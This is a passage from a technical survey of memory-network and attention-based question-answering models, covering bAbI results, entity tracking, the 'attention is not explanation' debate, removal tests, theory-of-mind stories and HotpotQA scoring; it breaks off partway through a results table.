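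The task DMN+ failed was basic induction. Sukhbaatar and colleagues' simpler network had solved it, but their larger one, which used ReLU between hops, had not. Xiong and colleagues suggested that a more complex update may prevent the network from learning some simple tasks. Sharing weights between hops can't be the only obstacle, because DMN+ used separate weights and still failed.

Repeated training also helped DMN+ somewhat. Its results on three tasks were unstable, so Xiong and colleagues trained the network ten times on them and kept the run with the lowest error on held-out questions. Its performance probably depends on the larger training set too. *Query-Reduction Networks for Question Answering* (Seo, Min and colleagues, 2016) reports that, with 1,000 questions per task, a public reimplementation failed 16 tasks and had a mean error of 33.2%, though a reimplementation may do worse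 than the original code.

The design also worked on images. Xiong and colleagues divided each picture into 196 regions and treated each one as a sentence. DMN+ scored 60.4% on a large collection of questions about photographs, compared with 58.9% for the best earlier system they listed.

A gate can also help the end-to-end network. Liu and Perez (2016), in *Gated End-to-End Memory Networks*, replaced the sum u + o with a mixture:

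u′ = T · o + (1 − T) · u

T contains a number between 0 and 1 for each position in the vectors, and the network computes T from the current query u. In the earlier milk example, the network reread "Joe picked up the milk" at the second hop because the query still contained the milk. If T is close to 1 everywhere, the milk disappears from the query, leaving only what the network has just read. The weight of "Joe travelled to the office" then rises from 0.06 to about 0.54, even with the same input vectors at both hops.

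With 10,000 training questions per task, the gates raised accuracy from 62.1% to 72.2% on positional reasoning and from 47.2% to 69.0% on path finding. With 1,000, accuracy on questions such as "Who gave the apple to Jeff?" rose from 86.6% to 99.0%. These results are the best of 30 runs for the larger training set and the best of 100 for the smaller one.

### Updating a record of the world while reading

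All these networks start searching for the milk only after they receive the question. *Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks* proposed doing most of the computation while reading the story. An entity network has a fixed number of slots, each of which can keep track of one person, object or place. It would update the milk's location whenever Joe carries it somewhere, so the milk's slot would already contain the answer when the question arrives.

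Each slot j has a key w, which stays fixed after training, and a content vector h, which changes with the story. For every new sentence, with vector s, the network updates all slots in parallel:

gⱼ = σ(sᵀhⱼ + sᵀwⱼ)

h̃ⱼ = φ(Uhⱼ + Vwⱼ + Ws)

hⱼ ← hⱼ + gⱼh̃ⱼ

hⱼ ← hⱼ / ‖hⱼ‖

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and φ is a simple function such as ReLU. All slots share the learned matrices U, V and W, so the same rules apply to every entity. The gate gⱼ determines how much the slot changes, and h̃ⱼ is the new information. The last line scales the content back to length 1.

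The gate has two terms because a sentence can affect an entity without naming it. Suppose a story contains "Mary picked up the ball" and then "Mary went to the garden". The first sentence matches the keys of both Mary and the ball, so the network can record in the ball's slot that Mary has it. The second sentence doesn't mention the ball, but it matches the content of the ball's slot, which now includes Mary. The network can therefore update the location in both slots to the garden. A memory network would make the same connection with a second hop after receiving the question.

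Scaling each slot's vector to length 1 makes the network gradually forget older information. For example, if Mary's slot contains "kitchen" with a weight of 1 and a new sentence adds "garden" with a weight of 2, the sum has a length of √5, or about 2.24. Scaling then reduces the weights to 0.45 for kitchen and 0.89 for garden. Each later move reduces the kitchen's weight further. This keeps the slot current but makes questions such as "Where was Mary before the garden?" harder to answer.

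The network answers questions as a single-hop memory network. It compares the question with the contents of all slots, takes a softmax-weighted average of those contents and computes the answer from that average.

This approach is most useful when the answer depends on nearly every sentence. The researchers tested it on stories about two agents that turn and move on a 10-by-10 grid, with a question about where each agent ends up. The answer may depend on as many as T − 2 of a story's T lines. The researchers gave the end-to-end network T − 2 hops and reported the best of five runs for each model.

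| Model | Error, 10 lines | Error, 20 lines | Error, 40 lines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End-to-end memory network | 9% | 63% | 90% |
| LSTM | 0% | 16% | 23% |
| Entity network | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An entity network trained on stories of up to 20 lines also made no errors at 40 lines and got 8% wrong at 80. The end-to-end network may have done poorly partly because 38 hops are hard to train, but needing so many hops is itself a weakness of searching the story after reading it.

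The entity network has to select what to store before it receives the question, which is a disadvantage. On the Children's Book Test, where a system fills in a missing word, the standard version got 48.4% of the names right. A simplified version, with one slot per candidate answer and no scaling, reached 61.6%. Scaling had hidden how often each candidate appeared in the passage, which is a useful clue. The memory network with self-supervision, which could use the question when searching the passage, had reached 66.6%.

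### What an observer can read out

The designs differ in what they reveal about an answer.

| Design | What an observer can see | What remains unclear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End-to-end memory network | The weight of every statement at every hop | How the network combined what it read |
| Dynamic memory network | The gate of every sentence at every hop | How much of a sentence's vector comes from other sentences |
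| Entity network | The words closest to each slot's content | Which sentences that content came from |
| Query-reduction network | The question as it changes, in words | What the vector contains beyond those words |

An example from Liu and Perez shows why a network can give a high weight to the right fact and still answer incorrectly. Fred takes a football and passes it to Mary, who drops it, and the question is "Who gave the football?" At its last hop, the network without gates put a weight of 0.93 on "Fred passed the football to Mary", the only supporting fact, but answered "Mary". Liu and Perez blamed misleading information from the earlier hops, when the network had also read "Mary dropped the football". The supporting fact also names both people, so the network still has to choose between them after finding it. The network with gates put a weight of 1.00 on the same fact and answered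 "Fred".

The contents of an entity network can be easier to interpret. Its researchers set each key to the embedding of a word and looked up the words closest to each slot's content. After a 12-sentence story, the closest words gave the correct location for both objects and all four people. The slot for the milk was closest to "garden", the answer to the question. But the slots for the rooms contained nothing useful, with "hallway" closest to the slot for the bedroom. The training questions never asked who was in a room, so training didn't reward the network for recording this. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) similarly tests whether language models can predict the state of every entity after each sentence.

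The query-reduction network of Seo and colleagues changes the question as it reads. In one of their examples, the question "Where is the apple?" becomes "Where is Sandra?" after the sentence "Sandra got the apple there". Once Sandra has dropped the apple and Daniel has picked it up, the question becomes "Where is Daniel?", which a later sentence answers. To get these wordings, they trained a decoder to recover the original question from its vector and applied it to the intermediate vectors. Because they trained it only on complete questions, the decoder may produce a clear question even when the vector contains something less clear.

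### Passing all 20 tasks

In December 2016, the entity network became the first model to pass all 20 bAbI tasks. It trained on 10,000 questions per task, without labels marking the supporting facts, and had a mean error of 0.5%. Its highest error was 4.1%, on questions that require three supporting facts. The query-reduction network also passed all 20 tasks, with a mean error of 0.3%.

In both cases, the researchers trained a separate network for each task and chose the best of many runs. Two later designs, *MEMO* (Banino, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2020) and *PonderNet* (Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, 2021), each passed all 20 tasks with a single network. The table compares the results with 10,000 questions per task.

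| Network | Training | Tasks passed | Mean error | Runs behind the figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entity network | One task at a time | 20 | 0.5% | Best of 10 for each task |
| Query-reduction network | One task at a time | 20 | 0.3% | Best of 50 for each task |
| Entity network | All tasks together | 16 | 7.4% | Best of 5 |
| MEMO | All tasks together | 20 | 0.21% | Best run |
| Transformer with PonderNet | All tasks together | 20 | 0.15% | Average of 5 |

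For the entity network, the choice of run matters less than whether it trains on the tasks separately or jointly. When trained on all tasks together, it averaged a 9.7% error over five runs, close to the 7.4% of its best run. But even the best run got 63.0% of path-finding questions wrong, compared with 2.3% for the network trained on path finding alone. MEMO's best run passed the three-fact task, but the average accuracy over its five best settings was 94.2%, just under the 95% pass mark.

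The entity slots also explain only part of the original success, which depended on word order too. When the researchers encoded each sentence as a sum of its word embeddings, which discards word order, the entity network failed six tasks and its mean error rose to 10.9%. The slots still helped, since an end-to-end network with the same encoding had an error of 15.6%.

None of these networks passed all the tasks with the original 1,000 questions. The entity network failed 15 of them and had a mean error of 29.6%, about twice that of the end-to-end network. The query-reduction network did much better, failing five tasks with three layers and seven with two. With three layers, it got only 1.2% of three-fact questions wrong, probably because it processes sentences in order and so doesn't have to learn separate position vectors from few examples. The layers served the same purpose as hops, since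 a single layer got 68.2% of these questions wrong. The dynamic memory network still did better with 1,000 questions, passing 18 tasks, but it had fact labels.

### Linking pairs that never occur together

Banino and colleagues at DeepMind argued that bAbI's training and test stories are similar enough for networks to solve the tasks without reasoning. They designed MEMO alongside a new test based on experiments on the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. Suppose someone sees a girl with a woman one day, and the same girl with a man a few weeks later. They may infer that the woman and the man are connected without having seen them together.

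The test, called paired associative inference, uses photographs. The researchers take a random sequence A–B–C and store the pairs A–B and B–C in separate slots. They do the same for 15 other sequences, which gives a memory of 32 pairs. In a direct question, the network sees A and must choose between B and a wrong picture. In an indirect question, it sees A and must choose between C and the C of another sequence in the same memory. To answer, it has to find B, which doesn't appear in the question, and use it to find C. The test photographs are new, so the network can't learn the associations in advance. Guessing gives 50% accuracy.

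Longer sequences require chaining more stored pairs, such as three to link A to D and four to link A to E. Banino and colleagues compared MEMO with the end-to-end memory network, the differentiable neural computer and the Universal Transformer, which applies the same transformer layer repeatedly.

| Question | Stored pairs needed | End-to-end | Neural computer | Universal Transformer | MEMO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
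| Three items: A to B | 1 | 98.2% | 98.6% | 97.4% | 99.8% |
| Three items: A to C | 2 | 61.0% | 96.9% | 85.6% | 98.3% |
| Four items: A to C | 2 | 48.7% | 49.4% | 54.9% | 98.9% |
| Four items: A to D | 3 | 48.6% | 58.6% | 44.2% | 97.2% |
| Five items: A to B | 1 | 95.7% | 98.9% | 96.9% | 99.2% |
| Five items: A to C | 2 | 48.7% | 48.7% | 41.9% | 87.3% |
| Five items: A to E | 4 | 48.3% | 48.8% | 47.9% | 84.5% |

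The older models could retrieve a stored pair, so their problem was linking pairs. The length of the chain doesn't fully explain this problem, because the neural computer answered 96.9% of A-to-C questions correctly with three-item sequences and only 49.4% with four, although these questions require linking two pairs in both cases. Longer sequences put more pairs into memory, 48 for four items and 64 for five, and mix more kinds of questions in training. Something about the larger task kept the older models from learning to link even two pairs.

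MEMO stores the items of a fact separately, whereas the end-to-end network adds them into one vector. MEMO learns how much to use each item for matching and for reading. It also reads the memory with several sets of attention weights at once, as transformers do, and rescales the query after each hop to keep training stable.

Banino and colleagues tested the effects of keeping items separate and of the improved reading mechanism on A-to-C questions with three-item sequences. Accuracy was 73.3% with separate items alone, 52.8% with the reading mechanism alone, and 97.6% with both.

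MEMO still had trouble finding shortest paths. The task was to name the points on the shortest path between two points in a random network of 20. MEMO named the first point on the path correctly 94.4% of the time when each point had three links, but only 69.2% of the time when each had five. The other models reached at most 30% with five links.

### Learning when to stop

Sukhbaatar and colleagues fixed the number of hops in advance, and Kumar and colleagues used labels to teach their network when to stop. MEMO learns when to stop from the answers. After each hop, a small recurrent network receives the number of hops so far and a measure of how much the attention weights have changed since the previous hop, and it outputs a probability of continuing, up to a fixed maximum. If the weights barely change, another hop would read the same information again.

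Like hard selection, stopping is an all-or-nothing decision, so the error in the answer can't train it directly. Banino and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning, which makes decisions more likely when a correct answer follows them. They also added a penalty to discourage unnecessary hops. On the three-item questions, MEMO converged on three hops, while the neural computer needed ten steps for similar accuracy.

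PonderNet, by two of the same researchers and a colleague, avoids reinforcement learning by considering every possible stopping point during training. At each step n, the network produces an answer and a probability λₙ of stopping there if it hasn't stopped already. The overall probability of stopping at step n is

pₙ = λₙ(1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λₙ₋₁)

If the first three values of λ are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the network stops at step one with probability 0.2, at step two with 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and at step three with 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32. Training minimizes the average error of the answers, weighted by these probabilities, so small changes in λ change the error smoothly, as in soft selection. A second term in the training loss keeps the probabilities close to a preset pattern, so that the network tries different numbers of steps.

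A transformer with this stopping method needed 1,658 steps for the 20 bAbI tasks, while the Universal Transformer, which uses an older one, needed 10,161. On A-to-C questions with three-item sequences, the transformer with the newer method was 97.9% accurate, about the same as MEMO.

The number of hops affects how a network finds an answer, even when it doesn't affect accuracy. In one example, a trained copy of MEMO that used three hops read the pair A–B in the first hop. In the second, it put most of its weight on B–C, but also some on A–B and on the pair containing the wrong picture. Another copy, which used seven hops and was just as accurate, read A–B in its first two hops and B–C in the next three, with nearly all the weight on one pair at a time. Attention weights from one trained copy are therefore a poor guide to how another copy solves the same problem.

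## Testing whether the selected facts explain the answer (2018 onwards)

Attention weights can differ between equally accurate copies of a network, but they might still show how one copy reached its answers. Someone who presents the weights as an explanation may be making any of three claims, each of which needs its own test.

| Claim | Test |
| --- | --- |
| The network selected the facts that people labelled | Compare the weights with the labels |
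| The answer depends on the selected facts | Change the facts or the weights and see whether the answer changes |
| The order of the hops follows the steps of the inference | Change what one hop reads and see where the next hop goes |

The weights that Sukhbaatar and colleagues published support only the claim about labels, and unevenly. For "Where is John?", the first hop put 0.60 of its weight on the labelled fact, "John travelled to the bathroom", and 0.37 on an earlier, outdated move. In a story about sizes, the second and third hops put 0.88 and 0.90 on the two labelled facts, but the first hop put only 0.21 on the five statements printed in the figure. The rest must have gone to slots that the figure leaves out, perhaps the empty ones that pad short stories.

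*Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what caused the model's answer. An explanation can have either property without the other. Agreement with human labels is evidence that an explanation is plausible.

### What a statement contributes to an answer

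In the end-to-end network, part of the second claim follows from the arithmetic. Each hop adds what it reads to the query, so the final query is the question's vector u¹ plus everything the network has read. If wₐ is the row of the matrix W that belongs to answer a, the score of that answer is

wₐ·u¹ + Σₖ Σᵢ pᵢᵏ wₐ·cᵢᵏ

Here pᵢᵏ is the weight of statement i at hop k, and cᵢᵏ is its output vector at that hop. The first term is the score the answer would get from the question alone. Every other term multiplies a statement's weight by the match between its output vector and the answer. The published weights are only the first of these two factors.

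In this invented one-hop example, the network chooses between "office" and "kitchen", and the question itself favors neither answer. The third column shows how much more closely each output vector matches "office" than "kitchen".

| Statement | Weight | Preference for "office" | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joe picked up the milk | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Joe travelled to the office | 0.20 | 10 | 2 |
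| Fred went to the kitchen | 0.10 | −10 | −1 |

"Office" leads by 1, which gives it a probability of 73%. The statement with the most weight contributes nothing to this lead. Deleting that statement makes the softmax divide its weight between the other two, which raises the probability of "office" to 97%. Deleting the journey to the office instead lowers the probability to 22%, and the answer becomes "kitchen".

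With more than one hop, a statement can also affect the answer by changing what later hops read. In the earlier two-hop example, the first hop gave a weight of 0.91 to "Joe picked up the milk". That statement's output vector contained only Joe, so it contributed nothing directly to any room. But without it, both hops would divide their weight equally between the office and the kitchen, and the probability of "office" would fall from 97% to 50%. The formula leaves out this effect because it treats the second hop's weights as fixed.

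The formula also needs changes for other versions of the network. With layer-wise sharing, the matrix H transforms the query between hops, so a contribution from an early hop passes through H once for each later hop. The larger network that solved path finding sets negative numbers in the query to zero, so its score doesn't split exactly into one term per statement. In all versions, the output vector includes a learned vector for the statement's position, so part of a contribution may come from that position rather than from the statement's words.

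### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights agree with other measures of importance and whether different weights lead to a different output. Both should hold if the weights explain a prediction. The datasets included the first three bAbI tasks.

Their model reads a text with two LSTMs, one running forwards and one backwards, which produce a vector for each word. It then makes a single soft selection over the words, giving each an attention weight, and computes the answer from the weighted average of their vectors. For each word, they measured how sensitive the output is to a small change in the word (the gradient, with the attention weights held fixed) and how much the output changes when they delete the word. They ranked the words by each measure and compared these rankings with the ranking by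 attention weight using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

| bAbI task | Accuracy | Attention and gradient | Attention and deletion | Attention and gradient, words encoded separately |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: one supporting fact | 100% | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| 2: two supporting facts | 65% | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.68 |
| 3: three supporting facts | 64% | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

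With the LSTMs, agreement was weak on tasks 1 and 3 and absent on task 2. It was much higher with a simpler encoder that processed each word on its own. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that many irrelevant words can add noise to τ, and that neither gradients nor deletion gives the true importance of a word. But on nearly all the datasets, these two measures agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention.

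They then shuffled each input's attention weights 100 times. In many cases the output barely changed, even when one word had received most of the weight. Finally, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but still gave nearly the same output. For question answering, they allowed the output probabilities to shift by at most 0.05 in total. In one bAbI example, with the statements "John travelled to the garden" and "Sandra travelled to the garden" and the question "Where is Sandra?", the new weights changed the output by only 0.003.

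Shuffling the attention weights has so little effect partly because the encoder produces similar vectors for different words. If all the vectors were identical, any weights would give the same average. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) measured this similarity as *conicity*, the average cosine between each vector and their mean, which is 1 when all the vectors point the same way. On bAbI task 1, an ordinary LSTM had a conicity of 0.56. Adding a training penalty for similar vectors reduced it to 0.07, while accuracy rose slightly, from 99.1% to 100%. Across the paper's datasets, the modified network's attention weights explained its predictions more faithfully.

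Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the results on agreement but objected to the altered weights. A trained network computes its weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model, but Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each input, without showing that any network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false. In the bAbI example, the altered weights may be less surprising than they seem, because according to Wiegreffe and Pinter they moved to another occurrence of the correct answer word. Those weights would still give a reader the wrong idea of whose journey mattered.

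Wiegreffe and Pinter ran their own experiments on tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a film review is positive. They first gave every word the same weight to check whether the model needed attention. On a task that separates business from world news, the F1 score was 0.960 with equal weights and 0.964 with learned ones, so changing the weights on that task reveals little about whether attention explains the answer. On predicting diabetes from hospital records, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706.

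Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained networks to imitate a model's predictions while using different attention weights. On film reviews, one such network scored 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original, although its weights differed substantially. This answered their own objection, since a single network now produced the alternative weights for every review. They then gave fixed sets of weights to a simple model that processes each word separately. It scored 0.905 with weights from an ordinary LSTM, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a network trained to produce different ones. The ordinary weights therefore contained information about which words mattered, even though other weights could produce the same predictions.

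Neither pair of researchers tested a multi-hop memory network, and Wiegreffe and Pinter left question answering to future work. The end-to-end network sums the word embeddings of each sentence separately, so it is more like the simple encoder in the last column of the table. But Jain and Wallace reported that this encoder did much worse than the LSTMs on question answering, so its high agreement comes from a poor model. The dynamic memory network and DMN+ pass information between sentences, so the warning about LSTMs applies to them more directly.

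Attention weights can also be nearly the same whether a model succeeds or fails. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a language model that was told not to use a certain word. Where the pressure to use the word was high, its mention in the instruction received an average weight of 0.011 when the model used the word and 0.012 when it avoided it. The weights on "Do not" were 0.006 in both cases.

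### Removing facts, or keeping only those selected

A removal test changes the input instead of the weights. Researchers delete the selected facts to see whether the answer changes, or keep only those facts to see whether it stays the same. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations* describes an experiment in which Serrano and Smith (2019) removed words in order of importance and recorded how soon the model's decision flipped. Ranking words by attention weight multiplied by its gradient worked better than ranking them by weight alone. The formula for the end-to-end network suggests why. With one hop, the gradient of an answer's score with respect to a statement's weight is wₐ·cᵢ, so multiplying it by the weight gives exactly the statement's direct contribution to the score.

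The milk story illustrates several weaknesses of these tests:

- **Backup facts.** "Joe left the milk" implies that Joe had picked it up. A network might rely on "Joe picked up the milk" but use the other statement when the first is missing. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that the network ignored the deleted fact.
- **Shifted positions.** The end-to-end network counts statements backwards from the question, so deleting one gives every older statement a new position. An empty memory in its place would avoid this, and networks trained with random empty memories have already seen such input.
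- **Too few choices.** If only "Joe left the milk" and "Joe travelled to the office" remain, the office is the only room left. A network could answer correctly by naming the only room it finds, without connecting the two facts.

Researchers now check attention in language models by removing text. These models have many *attention heads*, each with its own set of weights. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses two measures. One is the drop in the log-probability of the model's response after the highest-scoring pieces of text are removed. The other is whether larger predicted effects go with larger actual ones when random sets of pieces are removed. The second measure can reveal when a method finds the most important sentence but ranks the others badly.

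Averaging the attention weights of all heads predicted these effects poorly for Phi-3.5-mini, one of the models tested. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore learned a coefficient for each head from 2,000 examples, with 32 random removals each. The scores were about as accurate as those from methods that repeat the removals for every new example, and much faster to compute. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) also got strong results from a single head when the answer was a passage copied from the text. Attention weights can predict what a model depends on, but researchers first need removal tests to find out which weights to use.

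Cohen-Wang and colleagues also distinguish text that influenced an answer from text that supports it. A model might answer "office" by using a shortcut, even though the story contains two statements that prove the answer. Citing those statements would help a reader check the answer, but wouldn't explain how the model reached it.

Another option is to block a path inside the model without changing the text. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) did this with 21 language models on multiple-choice questions by preventing the answer options from attending to the passage before them. Average accuracy fell from 69.3% to 42.5%. The drop shows that the models needed that path, but it doesn't show which facts they obtained through it.

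### Withholding the question or the story

A removal test can show that an answer depends on a fact, but not that the question led the network to that fact. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) tested how well networks do without the question or without the story. To remove the question, they assigned questions at random but kept each story with its correct answer. To remove the story, they randomized the stories instead. On bAbI, they used a three-hop key-value memory network.

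| bAbI task | Question and story | Question only | Story only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: one supporting fact | 100% | 18% | 53% |
| 2: two supporting facts | 100% | 17% | 86% |
| 3: three supporting facts | 39% | 22% | 60% |
| 7: counting | 94% | 48% | 85% |
| 16: basic induction | 48% | 26% | 47% |
| 18: size reasoning | 93% | 91% | 53% |
| 20: agent's motivation | 100% | 70% | 100% |

With the story alone, the network scored at least 50% on 14 of the 20 tasks. On task 2, it found the right place 86% of the time without knowing which object the question was about. Possibly only a few objects move in each story, which makes the question easier to predict. Deleting the last journey of the person holding the football could change this network's answer too, although it can't have used the question to find that journey. On size reasoning, the question alone was almost enough to get the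 right answer.

The results on tasks 3 and 16 are harder to interpret because the complete network did badly on both. On task 3 it did worse with the right questions than with random ones, which suggests a problem in training. The extended 2014 network had answered every question correctly on both tasks, so the shortcuts Kaushik and Lipton found don't account for that performance. More generally, their results show that the data contain shortcuts, but a network that receives both the question and the story may not use them.

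They found similar problems in the Children's Book Test. The same kind of network got 55.7% of missing verbs right from the question alone and 52.5% when it also had the passage. For names, a version that stored whole sentences scored 22.8% with only the last sentence of the passage and 22.6% with all 20. These scores are well below the best that Hill and colleagues reported, so a better network might gain more from the passage. On questions about CNN news articles, a different model's score fell from 77.8% to 38.3% without the question and to 25.6% without the article. Results like these are a useful check on claims about chaining, and later researchers also found shortcuts in multi-hop questions about real text.

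### Stories about false beliefs

Removal tests work best when the shortened story is still a normal one and its correct answer is known. *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues, 2018) introduced stories that nearly meet these conditions, based on an experiment with children. In the experiment, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Anne moves it to a box, and the children have to say where Sally will look for it. The correct answer is the basket, but most children under three choose the box.

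In one of the new stories, Anne and Sally are both in the kitchen, and the milk is in the fridge. Sally leaves, and Anne then moves the milk to the pantry. Sally will look for the milk in the fridge. Without the sentence about her leaving, she would have seen the move and would look in the pantry. That sentence mentions neither the milk nor either possible answer, so a network can't find it by matching words with the answer.

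In a third type of story, Anne then leaves and Sally returns. All containers are transparent, so Sally sees that the milk is in the pantry, but Anne still thinks Sally will look in the fridge. Nematzadeh and colleagues asked four questions about each type: where the milk was at first, where it really is, where Sally will look, and where Anne thinks Sally will look. The first two test whether a network has kept track of the facts.

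They trained four networks on 10,000 examples. The first was the end-to-end network, and the second was the same network with an additional memory for each character, containing only what that character had witnessed. The third was the entity network. The fourth was a relation network, which considers every pair of sentences together with the question. In the harder version, each test story contained four such episodes, with one question at the end.

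| Network | One episode | Several episodes | Several episodes and random sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End-to-end network | 100% | 82.4% | 77.0% |
| With a memory for each character | 100% | 91.1% | 87.4% |
| Entity network | 100% | 93.7% | 88.6% |
| Relation network | 100% | 94.3% | 76.8% |

Some averages hide large failures. In stories with several episodes, the end-to-end network correctly predicted where Sally would look 78.2% of the time if she had seen the move, but only 17.3% of the time if she had left, so it usually failed to account for her departure. The entity network failed only the questions about where the milk was at the beginning, answering about 75% of them correctly. This fits its design, which gradually fades old information from each slot.

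The end-to-end network's 100% score with one episode comes from its best training run. Across all runs, its median accuracy was only about 50% on where Sally would look in the two types of story that involve a false belief. Nematzadeh and colleagues suspected that the network had trouble because these similar stories require different answers to the same question. When they changed the data so that both had the same answer, the median rose to nearly 100%.

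Reducing the memory from 50 slots to 10 raised the end-to-end network's accuracy from 5.1% to 97.5% on questions about where Sally would look after missing the move. The main results give 17.3% for the larger memory, but the improvement is large either way. Ten slots hold at most two episodes, so the smaller memory excluded most of the irrelevant ones. The network could therefore learn the right response to a single episode but couldn't pick out the relevant episode from several. A high score with the small memory would overstate its ability to select facts.

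The random sentences test dependence in the opposite direction, by adding text that should not affect the answer. Each sentence had a 10% chance of being preceded by an unrelated one. Accuracy fell for every network, even on stories with one episode, where the end-to-end network dropped from 100% to 90.3%. Nematzadeh and colleagues concluded that the networks were not using the meaning of the sentences. The end-to-end network's drop could also have a narrower explanation, since each added sentence shifts the positions of the older ones.

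Later tests of this kind have a wider range of questions. *Explore Theory of Mind* (2024) describes a program that generates stories and tracks what each character knows to produce reliable answers. The program can generate questions about any earlier state, such as where an object was before a certain event, and it marks a question as interesting if the answer depends on which character the question is about.

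### Testing the order of the hops

Even if an answer depends on all the selected facts, the network may not have used them in the order it read them. In the size story, the second hop read "The suitcase is bigger than the chest" and the third read "The chest is bigger than the chocolate". A network can compare the suitcase with the chocolate by chaining the facts in that order, but it can do so just as well by starting from the chocolate or by reading both facts at once.

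A direct test would replace what one hop has read and check whether the next hop selects a different fact. In the two-hop milk example, replacing Joe with Fred in the query after the first hop makes the second hop put a weight of 0.95 on "Fred went to the kitchen", and the answer changes from "office" to "kitchen". This invented network therefore uses the person it found first to look for a place. Sukhbaatar and colleagues didn't report such a test, so their published weights don't show whether their network does the same. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) describes a related method for language models, which replaces one internal vector with its counterpart from a run on corrupted input and measures how much the probability of the correct answer falls.

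Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, show how an orderly sequence of steps can mislead. They studied models that take several reasoning steps as vectors instead of words, including Coconut, which Sukhbaatar and Weston helped design. On questions that require following links through a graph, Coconut's steps seem to represent several possible next points at first, and later only those that lead to the target. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in a control model that didn't pass any vector from one step to the next.

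Removing all six steps during testing lowered Coconut's accuracy on the graph questions only from 98.0% to 97.8%, so the model didn't need them there. On arithmetic problems, removing the steps lowered accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7%. These were small models, each trained on a single task, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

The graph results also show why removing a step can't, on its own, establish whether that step helps explain the answer. When Aswal and colleagues strongly amplified the parts of the vectors to which the model's error was most sensitive, many of Coconut's answers changed, far more than when they amplified random parts. So a step can affect a model's answer even if the model can do without it, perhaps because the model has another way to solve the problem when the step is missing.

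## Multi-hop questions about real text and their shortcuts (2018 onwards)

The bAbI simulator could label supporting facts because it had generated the stories, but in ordinary text someone has to read the passage and mark them. For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) paid online workers to write 112,779 questions about Wikipedia articles and to mark the sentences that each answer depends on. These labels made strong supervision possible on real text and let researchers score a system's choice of facts separately from its answer.

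### Questions that join two articles

Each worker saw the opening paragraphs of two articles and had to write a question that required both. About three quarters of the time, the first article had a hyperlink to the second. A link usually means the two subjects are related, so the linked article can supply a bridge entity. To answer "When was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?", a reader must first identify Thom Yorke, then find his date of birth.

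The other pairs came from 42 lists of similar things, such as high mountains, and were used for comparison questions. "Did LostAlone and Guster have the same number of members?" requires two facts but no chain, because the question names both bands and a reader can look them up in either order. The wording of a comparison question affects whether a reader needs both articles. An article about Iron Maiden is enough to answer "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?", but asking whether the two bands come from the same country requires both.

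Yang and colleagues tried to keep easy questions out of the tests. They moved 18,089 questions, most of which needed only one paragraph, into the training set, along with 56,814 that a neural network answered with high confidence. They checked 100 of the remaining questions by hand and judged that one paragraph was enough for only 6%.

The test has two versions. In the *distractor* setting, a system receives ten paragraphs: the two that the worker saw and eight others that share many words with the question. In the *full wiki* setting, it has to search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, more than five million of them.

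### Separate and joint scores

One published bridge question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the album *Apple* was released. The answer is Malfunkshun, and the link is the singer Andrew Wood, whom the question describes but doesn't name. The last column shows an invented selection with one missing sentence and one extra.

| Sentence | Content | Marked by the worker | Selected |
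| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | *Return to Olympus* is Malfunkshun's only album | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | It came out after the death of the band's singer, Andrew Wood, later of Mother Love Bone | Yes | No |
| 3 | Stone Gossard released it on his label | No | No |
| 4 | Mother Love Bone was a rock band from Seattle | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | The band was active from 1987 to 1990 | No | No |
| 6 | Wood was its frontman | Yes | Yes |
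| 7 | Wood died days before the planned release of *Apple* | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | *Apple* came out a few months later | No | Yes |

Precision P is the share of selected sentences that the worker marked, and recall R is the share of marked sentences that the system selected. Both are 4/5 here, so

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = (2 × 0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8

The exact-match score is 0 because the two sets differ. The missing sentence 2 is the only one that connects Wood to Malfunkshun, so the selected sentences don't prove the answer. F1 treats all sentences alike, so leaving out sentence 4 instead would give the same 0.8, even though it would weaken the evidence much less.

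For answers, F1 compares words instead of sentences. The joint score multiplies the answer's precision by the supporting facts' precision, does the same for recall, and computes F1 from the two products. With the answer "Malfunkshun", the joint F1 is also 0.8. With "Malfunkshun band", the answer's precision drops to 0.5 while its recall stays at 1, which gives a joint precision of 0.4, a joint recall of 0.8 and a joint F1 of 0.53. A high joint score means that a system found both the answer and the facts, but not necessarily that it used the facts to find the answer.

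Yang and colleagues tested a recurrent network with attention, which they trained on the answers and the marked sentences. The scores below are averages over all test questions, multiplied by 100.

| Setting | Answer F1 | Supporting-fact F1 | Joint F1 | Joint exact match |
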